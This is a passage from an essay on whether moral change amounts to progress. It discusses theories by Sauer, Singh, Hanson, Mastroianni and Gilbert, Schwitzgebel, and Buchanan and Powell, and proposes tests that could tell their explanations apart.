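The theory also gives us some reason to trust inclusive values more than exclusive ones. Frightened people often have false beliefs about the groups they fear, and if they exclude others because of those beliefs, better information would count against the exclusion. The theory is less helpful when the danger is real. Someone who cares less about strangers during a famine may be making no factual mistake, and she isn't shown to be wrong just because safer people care more.

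Sauer, who thinks moral progress doesn't require moral facts, looks for mechanisms that push societies to improve even though history has no goal. He adapts Hegel's idea of "the cunning of reason", in which people bring about results they never intended. Bett's case could be an example, because the men who wrote the constitution gave a slave a legal argument that many of them had probably never considered. Unintended results can also be bad, though, so anyone who explains progress this way needs to show why the mechanisms favour improvements.

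### Can whole cultures converge on a mistake?

Many societies could independently adopt the same values without having discovered a moral truth. According to the anthropologist Manvir Singh's theory of cultural convergence, people keep customs that seem useful for their goals, such as soothing a baby or healing the sick. Because people everywhere have similar goals, societies with no contact develop similar lullabies, marriages, hero stories and ways of administering justice. They also develop shamans, who enter trances to deal with spirits and often claim to cure illness or foresee the future. Shamanism is common because it appeals to people, and a moral belief might become common for the same reason.

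In a 2026 exchange about this theory, some commentators argued that it explains why cultures converge but not why they make moral progress. They thought that including more people in the moral community and giving up cruel punishments went against what had seemed useful to the group. In their view, empathy, reflection and institutions led societies to abandon customs that would otherwise have lasted. This may be right about some reforms, but usefulness could explain others, as when a ruler gives up torture because it produces false confessions.

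Another commentary, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, argues that people learn their goals from others and that these goals change over time. Suppose a society used to judge punishments by whether victims felt avenged, and now judges them by whether offenders commit fewer crimes. Prisons with workshops may serve the new goal just as well as public whippings served the old one. We can know that the society kept what worked in both periods without knowing whether the new goal is better.

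### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson worries about the direction of recent changes. He argues that for most of history there were many small cultures, and those whose values served them badly tended to die out, be conquered or copy more successful neighbours. Modern cultures are larger and fewer, and peace and wealth let them survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Their values still change quickly, but competition no longer removes many of the harmful changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as one sign of it. Drift in his sense can include changes people make for good reasons, such as having fewer children to pursue other things they value.

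The survey data show that neighbouring countries have become more alike, as Hanson would expect, but the world as a whole has become more varied. There may still be plenty of different cultures for selection to act on.

A more basic objection is that values can help a culture survive without being good. The farming states that destroyed the foragers were very successful in Hanson's sense, but Cofnas thinks the average early farmer was probably worse off than a forager in many ways. Weaker competition may have let people give up values that were useful mainly for conquering their neighbours. If so, some of what Hanson calls drift could be an improvement.

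But Hanson's worry doesn't depend on equating success with goodness. Someone who thinks modern values are the best so far should also want them to last. If those values lead to such low birth rates that their supporters gradually disappear, other values will replace them, which may not be better. This is a reason to ask whether a culture can sustain its values, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong.

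### Why people think morality is declining

Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is getting worse, and that surveys have recorded this belief for at least 70 years. Yet people's descriptions of how those around them behave now have hardly changed over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, so the past seems kinder than it was.

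This need not conflict with the sceptic's claim that people flatter the present. The surveys mostly concern how kindly and honestly people behave, whereas Schwitzgebel and Huemer are mainly interested in what people think is right. Someone can believe that her society has better views about slavery than it had in 1800 and also that her neighbours are less honest than they were when she was a child.

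The steady ratings are good evidence against a dramatic collapse, but they don't show that behaviour has stayed the same. If people became more considerate and came to expect more consideration, they might give one another the same ratings as before. The same could happen if behaviour and standards both fell. Because people rate one another by the standards of their own time, their ratings are a poor way to measure a change in those standards.

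### What would a common direction prove?

If historians found that societies with little contact had moved the same way on most of Schwitzgebel's 26 scales, and that few had moved back, this would be strong evidence that values don't change at random, but it wouldn't show that they had improved. When a reader made this point about an earlier version of the test, Schwitzgebel (2012) agreed that a one-way trend is at best evidence of something that progress requires. He still found rational progress a more attractive explanation than systematic decline, partly because of examples like Steven Pinker's of falling violence. That is reasonable for someone who already thinks violence is bad, but a person who admires warriors would call the same trend a decline.

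The more recent post also mentions a theory of "capitalist dominance", in which values change in a consistent direction that isn't moral. If every society came to admire people for what they own, and none ever returned to admiring anything else, this change would pass Schwitzgebel's test.

According to *Reply to Comments*, some critics of Buchanan and Powell doubt that greater inclusion is really progress, and some think that a theory of moral progress has to start from a moral theory. Buchanan and Powell hold that there are several kinds of moral progress, none of which reduces to the others. They are also wary of giving a final definition of progress, because people can be wrong about what morality requires. Their position is sensible, but it means that a society could improve in one way and get worse in another, which a chart of any single value would miss.

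To find out what drives a trend, we would need cases in which the explanations predict different outcomes. If wealth alone makes people liberal, their values should change back when they become poor. If people must feel safe to be liberal, a rich but frightened country should become less inclusive. If people have learned something, they should remember it in hard times, just as doctors wouldn't forget about germs in a recession. Some people should also accept the lesson even though they lose by it.

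Growing concern for animals is an especially useful case because self-interest doesn't easily explain it. Animals can't campaign for themselves, and many people benefit from treating them badly. A realist can say that people have discovered that animal suffering matters, while Cofnas can say that empathy has spread as life has become more peaceful. If a country kept strict animal welfare laws through a long depression, when people would most want cheap meat, wealth would seem a poor explanation for its concern, but empathy would still be a possible one.
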